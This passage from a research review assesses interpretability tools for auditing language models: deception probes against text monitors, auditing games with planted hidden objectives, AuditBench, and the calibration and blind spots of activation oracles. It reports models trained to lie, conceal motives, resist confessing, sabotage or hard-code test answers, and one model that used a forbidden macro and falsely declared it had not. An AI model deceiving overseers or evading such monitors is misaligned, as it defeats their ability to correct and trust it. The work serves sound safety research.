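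It is weaker evidence for premise 4, that the tool finds faults that simpler checks miss. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. Across eight models with planted goals, this check had a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. It requires the probabilities of the model's possible answers, but no activations or training.

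### Why comparisons with text monitors disagree

Cooney and colleagues got much worse results with probes. They had 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answer trivia questions under prompts that led them to be honest or to lie. The text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, read each model's answer and any written reasoning but not the system prompt. They also tested lies that Qwen models had learned in training. The table compares some of their results for the instruction-pair probe with those from *Telling FIBS*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

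| Test | What the text monitor read | Measure | Text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side tasks in SHADE-Arena | Actions | AUC | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Side tasks in BashArena | Actions | AUC | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Prompted lies, Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning and answer | Balanced accuracy | 98% | 84% |
| Prompted lies, Llama 3.3 | Answer | Balanced accuracy | 53% | 84% |
| Lies learned in training, Qwen | Reasoning and answer | Balanced accuracy | 82% | 52% |

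Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the text monitor could read. Kimi K2.6 writes out its reasoning, which often revealed when it was lying. Llama 3.3 does not, and the monitor did little better than chance on its answers. It could presumably detect that a trivia answer was wrong, but not whether it was a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately withheld the agents' reasoning from the monitor because they expect future models' reasoning to be less informative. Their results therefore do not show that probes outperform a monitor that can read the reasoning.

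The choice of threshold matters too. On the lies learned in training, the instruction-pair probe had an AUC of 75% but a balanced accuracy of only 52%. It could still rank responses to some extent, but its threshold, which came from everyday responses, was in the wrong place. When the false-alarm rate is fixed in advance, a change of setting results in missed lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the share of lies that the probe had to catch. When the probe's training data did not match the data it was used on, false alarms could rise to impractical levels.

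Comparing a probe with a text monitor also does not show whether using both would be better. Parrack and colleagues measured directly what the probe adds by comparing text monitors alone with the same monitors combined with instruction-pair probes. *Telling FIBS* lists their study among those where probes did at least as well as text monitors, while Natarajan and colleagues emphasise the misleading associations that the study found in the probes.

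### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

Models rarely lie spontaneously in tests, so researchers usually tell them to. A probe trained on these examples is useful only if spontaneous lies produce similar activations. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts also told the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive.

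| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 100% | 100% |
| Unprompted lies | Instructed lies | 98% | 99.9% |
| Unprompted lies | Unprompted lies | 93% | 98% |
| Instructed lies | Unprompted lies | 89% | 92% |

Training on instructed lies lowered balanced accuracy by only about four points. Instructed and unprompted lies also had related directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. But when the task was to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers, probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of the unprompted fabrications and 39% of the omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on unprompted lies.

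This is moderately encouraging for the usual training method, but it comes from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote. A language model also decided which unprompted responses were deceptive, and it agreed with a human rater on 82 to 85% of a sample. The perfect score on instructed lies may not show that the probe detects deception, since a probe can get that score by detecting the instruction.

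Probes transfer less well to lies that models learned in training than to lies they were prompted to tell. The probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" had a median balanced accuracy of 81% on Cooney and colleagues' prompted lies and 65% on the trained ones. When they repeated the test for one family of hidden behaviours with the behaviour described in the prompt, that probe scored 85%, so the training itself seems to have caused its difficulty. The instruction-pair probe stayed at chance, which suggests it could not detect this kind of lie in either form. The probes in *Telling FIBS* later reached AUCs of 90 to 99.7% on five of eight models with planted goals. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues' study. Training probes on more varied data may therefore help, although this test kept only lies that were visible in the models' reasoning.

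Poor results can also mean that the labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model may have learned a reflex, without judging the answers to be false. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret-service agent, assures the president that some documents are secure when they are not, but it adds stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case the claim was honest.

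The same doubt applies to one of the tests in *Telling FIBS*. The researchers chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to another answer. If the model switched, they labelled its new answer deceptive, but it may have switched because it treated the hint as evidence that the other answer was correct.

Falsehoods that nobody requested are about as hard to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), to which models developed in China often give false answers. The probes' AUC was at least 98% on all but the smallest model. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers from their text alone, so an outside text monitor could also have separated them. Haiku judged whether the answers were false, and calling them lies assumes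 that the models knew the true answers.

Written reasoning gives firmer labels, but only for some lies. A tester who relies on it will label a response honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention to deceive. A probe that detects only written plans would then look perfect. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their own results. They kept only trained lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief, which favoured the monitor that read the reasoning.

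They describe the difficulty as circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Test sets built this way contain only lies that some other method can expose, so the measured error rates may not hold for lies that leave no other evidence.

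## Whether access to internals helps automated auditors

A deception probe is built to detect a fault the tester has already named. Before releasing a model, developers also want to find faults that nobody has thought to look for, such as a habit of flattering one group of users. Auditors search for such faults. Their audits can also directly test premise 4, that interpretability tools reveal faults missed by checks that take less work, because researchers can hide a fault in a model and compare how often auditors find it with and without a given tool.

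### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and an auditor tries to discover what it is. A tool's uplift is how much it raises the auditor's success rate.

Marks and colleagues introduced the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes. It then learned to act on 47 of them while concealing why. Auditors had to find the motive behind this behavior, and three of the four human teams succeeded.

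People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced them with an investigator agent, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most for winning. But the main interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, helped only when the data used to train the autoencoder included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it worked largely as a complicated way of searching those documents, which a developer could do directly.

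### How AuditBench works

Testing tools on one model with one hidden motive can't show which tools are useful in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, with 14 planted behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, need a particular trigger.

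All the main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers used software to provoke confessions and had a language model rewrite the responses without the revealing parts. They then trained all the models to imitate the rewritten responses, and also gave half of them the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. This stronger training made that half confess less often.

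The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model counted the run as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

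The extra tools were of three kinds:

- **Output-based tools.** The agent could write the first words of the target's response (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue a raw text outside the chat format (text completion). Another option gave the agent summaries of 50 test conversations from Petri, an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour.
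- **Tools that read or alter internals.** Two of them were activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the tokens they would predict. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, in one version to make the target more honest and in the other to make it respond as it does to prefilled confessions.
- **Scaffolded output-based tools.** A second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for prefilling, user sampling or text completion, and the agent received all the responses.

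### What raised the success rate

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| The other four internal tools, on average | about 38–39% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

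(The figure for the four internal tools is inferred from the published averages.)

On average, the five internal tools had almost no effect on the overall success rate, but they raised it for some models and lowered it for others. They raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by almost four points.

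Even the gain on the first group may be partly due to tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings by trial on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had the milder training. The paper's main example of sparse autoencoders helping involves one of the behaviours used for tuning, a bias against regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained model. The sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found it in 15, so looking inside the model was not necessary. On the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

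Scaffolded text completion, an output-based tool, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a raw text resembles that training. The published averages imply that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. When those models also had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench therefore gives little support to premise 4, but it shows that output-based tools fail on the hardest cases.

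The project also included an unplanned test, in which simply reading the outputs exposed a real fault that the researchers had not known about. A language model searched 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted and found that some targets kept writing after their own answer, inventing the user's reply. The cause was a mistake in the training data for the models with the stronger training. The researchers corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

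### Useful evidence that agents did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent run an investigation. In one test, a language model saw only a tool's outputs and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether individual outputs would point an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent when it investigated. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

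Agents often did not use the tools they were given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

Tools could also distract the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made the target confess to faults it didn't have, and agents investigated these false confessions.

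Finally, agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The problem also occurred with tools that didn't use internals. When summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for flattery.

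### A game that an internal tool helped to win

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model with the hidden motive again and gave an auditing agent a natural language autoencoder, which describes the model's activations in words. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could provoke an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of the activations in that response. Some of the descriptions presented the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, agents with this tool succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

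This is the best evidence for premise 4 from an auditing game, since the tool's own training text did not include the invented documents. However, the definition of winning favors the tool. A report had to establish that the target knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. An auditor who sees only outputs has difficulty proving what a model knows, especially if the model was trained to conceal it. The researchers had added a clause to reward evidence from internals after finding that an earlier grading scheme gave it too little credit. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

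The autoencoder's benefit also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When they could search all the data, they tended to look in the later stages, where they expected the cause to be, and the autoencoder helped. The benefit depended on the layer too, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer contained no mention of reward models.

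*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) also gives a positive result. Its agent compared a model's activations from before and after the model was trained on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method requires a copy of the model from before that training, and identifying the subject does not necessarily reveal what is wrong with the model.

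### Predicting the causes of ordinary behaviour

In all these games, somebody planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether internal tools help to explain unexpected behaviour that arose by itself. The paper's software, CHIVE, collected responses to real user prompts, picked out the surprising responses and edited their prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

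The researchers turned such experiments into true-or-false claims. A claim was true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

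None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed the predictor's AUC by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the tool and its settings, and all the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also found no gain on Qwen3-8B or with predictors from OpenAI and Google. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

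The predictor used the tools' outputs. In the `randomNum` case, the autoencoder's description helped it recognise that the names had caused the error. But other outputs were misleading or missed the relevant information, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6%.

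This result is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it may seem. Every behaviour in the dataset had a cause that CHIVE had found by editing the prompt, so the dataset could not include a behaviour whose cause only an internal tool would reveal. The experiment's predictors also judged proposed causes, whereas an auditor must first discover that something is wrong.

### Audits of real models

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

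The training data confirmed the tool's suggestion, but an auditor might have thought of the same cause without it. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching and three other published cases to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. (People who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.)

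In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade it, and added a line of code declaring that it had used none. An auditor could detect the false declaration from the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested a possible motive, because they referred to misleading a grader.

Internal tools are harder to replace when auditors want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the autoencoder indicated that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. If models behave better when they suspect a test, developers who see only outputs may overestimate their safety. But nobody knows the correct percentage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another. They also note that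 asking the model afterward might reveal the same suspicion, if it answers honestly.

Most of these audits don't compare their results with those of an auditor who has only the transcript. In a blog post about their study, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that without this comparison, they generally can't tell how much the tools contributed. They still value the tools for evidence about internal states, but advise treating any causal claim based on them as suggestive. So these audits contain promising examples, but none shows an internal tool finding a fault that output-based checks would have missed.

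### Discovery and verdict

A test oracle determines whether one observed behaviour is correct, whereas an auditor produces a hypothesis about the model, such as "it gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback". Even if that hypothesis is true, it doesn't show whether a particular compliment was wrong, because the researcher's work may have been good.

A finding can still help developers build an oracle. Once they know about the bias, they can submit the same work under different names and require the same assessment, which is a metamorphic relation. This check doesn't need the internal tool that suggested the bias, and it has its own rates of missed faults and false alarms.

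Auditors can be useful for discovery at a much lower success rate than they need for judgement. If ten agents each have an independent 13% chance of finding a hidden motive, there is a 75% chance that at least one finds it. With a 3% chance each, the figure is 26%. The autoencoder's modest success rate is therefore more useful than it looks, but only if somebody can identify the correct report.

AuditBench provides little evidence about that second step. An agent could submit nine wrong guesses and still succeed if a tenth was right. Every target had a planted behaviour, so no agent could correctly report that a model was sound. The success rates therefore measure how often agents find the planted behaviour, but not how often they raise false alarms.

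*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Two is too few to establish a false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide their behaviour.

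Sheshadri and colleagues write that finding the right hypothesis is hard and checking it is easy. Karvonen and colleagues instead expect a leading model to guess roughly the right cause of most strange behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts, which makes choosing among the guesses the important skill. Their view fits cases where someone has already seen the behaviour that needs explaining, such as a model answering in Russian, while Sheshadri and colleagues' view fits audits of a model that usually behaves well, where the auditor may not know where to start.

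### Weak tools or weak use of tools

Low uplift may reflect how agents use interpretability tools rather than what the tools can reveal. AuditBench offers good evidence for this. Scaffolding raised the success of three output-based techniques by about 17 to 23 points without changing the techniques, and better support might do the same for internal tools. The agent couldn't choose what to ask the activation oracle or which conversations to use it on. It only received answers to one standard question about 50 fixed prompts. By contrast, the agent that won the other game could provoke a suspicious habit and then inspect the response. In *Activation Oracles*, which tested the tool without an agent, it matched or beat specialised tools on most tasks.

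There is also evidence that the tools themselves are weak. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training in four ways but made the tool only marginally more capable. The experiment on ordinary behaviour used a strong predictor that could direct its tools. On short transcripts, the researchers also gave it the autoencoder's description of every token at once, so that it didn't have to choose where to look, but this did not help either.

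Several experiments could separate the two explanations. One would replace a tool's output with a correct description of the planted behaviour, in the same format and with the same amount of noise. If agents still fail, the problem is how they use the evidence. Another would give the real outputs to experts or a much stronger model. If they can name the behaviour, the outputs contained the information and the agent failed to use it. AuditBench's test with ten guesses comes close to this second experiment, but the model reading the outputs was Claude Haiku 4.5, which also served as the agent.

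Both experiments need a control in which the tool's outputs come from a model without the planted behaviour. A judge who knows what to look for may see hints of it anywhere, and an agent may do better because a tool prompts it to ask about more subjects. If outputs from this model help just as much, the tool is not revealing anything about its target.

If even expert readers fail, the information may be missing from the activations, or present in a form that current tools can't express. Training a tool on cases with known causes would help distinguish these possibilities. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when they trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Training improved the models' predictions greatly, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. A second model trained on the same examples predicted the first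 model's behaviour equally well, so the first model's access to its own internals gave it no visible advantage. That result comes from two 8-billion-parameter models, which may be unable to report information that a better tool could extract.

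## How an interpretability tool can itself be checked

In an auditing game, the researchers know which behaviour they planted, so they can tell whether a tool helped to find it. A developer who uses the same tool on a newly trained model has no known answer to compare its results with. Premise 5 is that testers can still establish the tool's error rate, but checking the tool seems to raise the same problem the tool was meant to solve.

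### The regress and how to stop it

The argument against premise 5 runs as follows:

1. A tester has no oracle for some behaviour of a language model, so the tester uses a tool that reads the model's activations.
2. The tool's readings may be wrong, so the tester needs an oracle for the tool.
3. Nobody knows for certain what the activations mean, so there is no answer key for the readings.
4. A second tool could check the first, but then the second tool needs an oracle too, and so on.

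Software testers can use an oracle without certifying it first, as long as they measure how often it is wrong on cases where they know the answer independently. The mutants used to evaluate metamorphic relations are such cases. A planted behaviour lets testers measure an interpretability tool's errors in the same way. Because they created the fault, they already know the right verdict and don't need a further tool to check the first one, which ends the regress.

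Testers can also use seeded faults to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose they plant 20 faults, and a tool finds 16 of them along with 8 real ones. If the tool finds real faults at the same 80% rate, there are about 10 in total and 2 are still hidden. But the test results would look the same if the tool found only 40% of real faults, in which case there would be about 20 in total and 12 still hidden.

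Planting faults therefore replaces an endless series of checks with a single assumption, that planted faults are about as easy to detect as natural ones. Researchers can test part of this assumption by planting the same behaviour in several ways and checking whether the tool's success rate changes.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to read

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters each: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

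The researchers used seven training methods. Six trained a finished model further on demonstrations, invented documents or pairs of better and worse answers. The seventh put the behaviour into data from one model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by itself. The researchers also passed each trained model's behaviour on to a clean copy of the other model by training the copy only on the first model's answers.

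A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all the directly trained versions showed a given behaviour about equally often. An investigator model then tried to name the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Attempts that identified it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
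| Direct training, with the behaviour worked into the original data | 10.8% |
| Learning from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data leaves traces that a tool can detect. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers would not inherit those traces. Mixing in unrelated data, which is meant to make planted behaviours more realistic, had no consistent effect on the activation oracle. It made the behaviour harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and neither harder nor easier in four. The ranking of the training methods also varied with the behaviour and the base model.

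When a model has a planted secret, a tool's output often includes a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can succeed just by looking for such concepts. This may not work for natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, like the parameter names that misled Gemma about `randomNum`, in which case nothing in the tool's output looks out of place.

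This evidence supports the objection, but it doesn't measure the error rate on natural faults. The models in the first study were all small and had planted behaviours. The results do show that a tool's success on behaviours planted one way is weak evidence of its success on behaviours planted another way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways, with the strength of the behaviour held equal. Their main results also relied on comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version that hadn't yet acquired the behaviour. With a natural fault, there may be no such version.

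### How far to trust an activation oracle's answer

Activation oracles answer in fluent prose but don't indicate how likely an answer is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used known answers to find out whether a tester can recover that likelihood.

The test used 20 versions of each model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. Each version processed 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and the activation oracle then had to name the word from the activations alone. With three wordings of the question, this made 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. Without the activations, no method could have been right more than one time in 20.

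The researchers measured whether the confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones (the AUC), and also whether the scores were accurate as probabilities. For the latter, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated

Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ᵦ is the share of answers in the band that were right, and *c*ᵦ is the average confidence of all answers in the band. If an oracle always reports 100% confidence and is right 22% of the time, its calibration error is 78 percentage points. The table gives the range across four oracles built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

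| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | AUC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 40–53% | 56–78 |
| The probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 64–81% | 7–43 |
| The probability of the answer | 22–43% | 67–91% | 4–26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% | 6–18 |
| The probability of each word on a list of 20 | 53–65% | 92–96% | 8–13 |

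The numbers the oracles wrote were useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring every word on a list worked best, and it also showed that the oracles had more information than their answers revealed. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", but in a third to a half of those cases, the right word still scored highest on the list.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates, so they have to rely on agreement between samples or the probability of the answer. Bauer and colleagues tested agreement between samples on the same kind of task. A single answer was right 47% of the time. When they kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94% were right, but only 19% of the cases remained. This is usable as a partial oracle if the tester can accept having no verdict on about four cases in five.

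Some apparent errors come from the decision threshold. Bauer and colleagues found that an activation oracle was right only half the time about whether a model was flattering the user, because it nearly always answered "No". But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 83%, so a different threshold would have made it much more accurate. Choosing that threshold requires labelled cases. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune the sampling for agreement, but they used the result on other secret words and did not test whether the same setting gives accurate probabilities for a different kind of question.

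### Rebuilding the text instead of reading the activations

The secret words never appeared in the text, so an activation oracle could not find them there. In most other tasks, the text contains much of the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle works out what the text around an activation was and answers from that. Oracles can do this because they learn to predict the tokens near an activation. The answer may well be correct, but the oracle is then acting as an output-based check and will tend to repeat the errors of other such checks.

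A simple control is to ask a language model the questions the tool was asked, but give it the text instead of the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), this control matched or beat tools that describe activations in words on a group of datasets about features of the input. Success on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a tool extracts any information beyond what is in the text.

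Bauer and colleagues tried to design training data and tests that resist text inversion. For the training data, they had a language model split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on it. One of their tests gives an oracle the activations of identical tokens taken from different contexts. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will give the same answer each time.

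In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's activations, and 2.10 when given those of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than the underlying language model's score from reading the full text, which suggests that the activations provided useful information.

But the researchers also trained a control model on the same task, giving it the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. Even if the result held up, its meaning would be limited, because the control was a copy of the model under test and could compute much the same activations by reading the text. An oracle that only matched the control might still show where in the network some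 information is, but it would be no better than the control for monitoring. The researchers didn't estimate how often an oracle's answers come from text reconstructed from the activations, so a tester cannot yet correct an error rate for this.

### Blind spots that come from training

Training an activation oracle on a model's own activations seems a sensible way to audit that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. The table gives the results for versions that were trained only on the secret-word game and were willing to give hints.

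| The oracle learned from the activations of | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The specialised oracle was the worst at finding the word. A probe on its activations could usually identify the word, so the information had reached the oracle, but it failed to turn that information into an answer. Undoing the effect of its training in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability most consistently. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training, whatever the question, and so never helped it to answer. With versions trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

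Differential testing could expose such a blind spot. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. A tester who used both oracles would notice the disagreement. But two oracles trained on models with the same flaw might both miss that flaw.

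This matters more for natural faults than for planted ones. Researchers who plant a behaviour still have the clean model and can train the oracle on that. A fault that emerges gradually during a model's original training leaves no obvious clean version. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, oracles trained from models that already had the Italian-food or submarine behaviour rarely identified it. An error rate measured with a clean oracle may therefore be far too low for natural faults.

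### Testing an explanation by changing the input

All the measurements so far rely on planted behaviours or known labels. In their study of ordinary behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts to get known answers for behaviour that nobody had planted. A correct explanation of a response should predict the effect of an edit, and a tester can measure that effect without interpreting any activations.

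The researchers used only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, because their software's explanations often seemed compelling but many were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial rewording. Including these cases did not change the conclusions. Fully investigating one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

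The activation-reading tools did not help the study's predictor, but this result doesn't show how often the tools' statements were false. A tool can be accurate without helping, because the predictor gains nothing from a correct report of something obvious from the transcript.

This experiment uses an output-based test to check the interpretability tool, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace output-based testing with interpretability. Wherever a tester can edit the prompt and count the results, the experiment gives the answer directly and the tool is unnecessary. (The researchers didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.) The tool would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour, but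 for those questions the tester has no experiment to check the tool against.

Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend their test as a proxy. The test involves the same kind of question as the hard cases, why a model did something unusual, but in a setting where the answer is available. Success would be some reason to trust a tool where nothing else can check it, and failure would be a warning. This inference is only as good as the similarity between the two kinds of case. Still, this approach offers no other way to estimate an interpretability tool's error rate on natural behaviour, so testers who gave up output-based tests would also lose their means of checking the tool.

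### Checking automated interpretability research

AI agents now carry out whole interpretability studies, and their conclusions need checking too. One way to check them is to give an agent a question that human researchers have already answered and compare its answer with theirs. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) with circuits, groups of components inside a model that together perform a task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

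Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on each component, described its function and grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 then compared the descriptions with those in published analyses of six circuits. The agent seemed to do well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. The researchers found several reasons to distrust the comparison:

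- **The human answers were sometimes doubtful.** A published analysis described one component as attending to the previous token. In a check on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.
- **Claude already knew some of the answers.** Without running any experiments, it could list the components of the circuit in the Mary and John example and say what each one did. It didn't mention this while it was working as the agent, and its descriptions mostly avoided the published terms.
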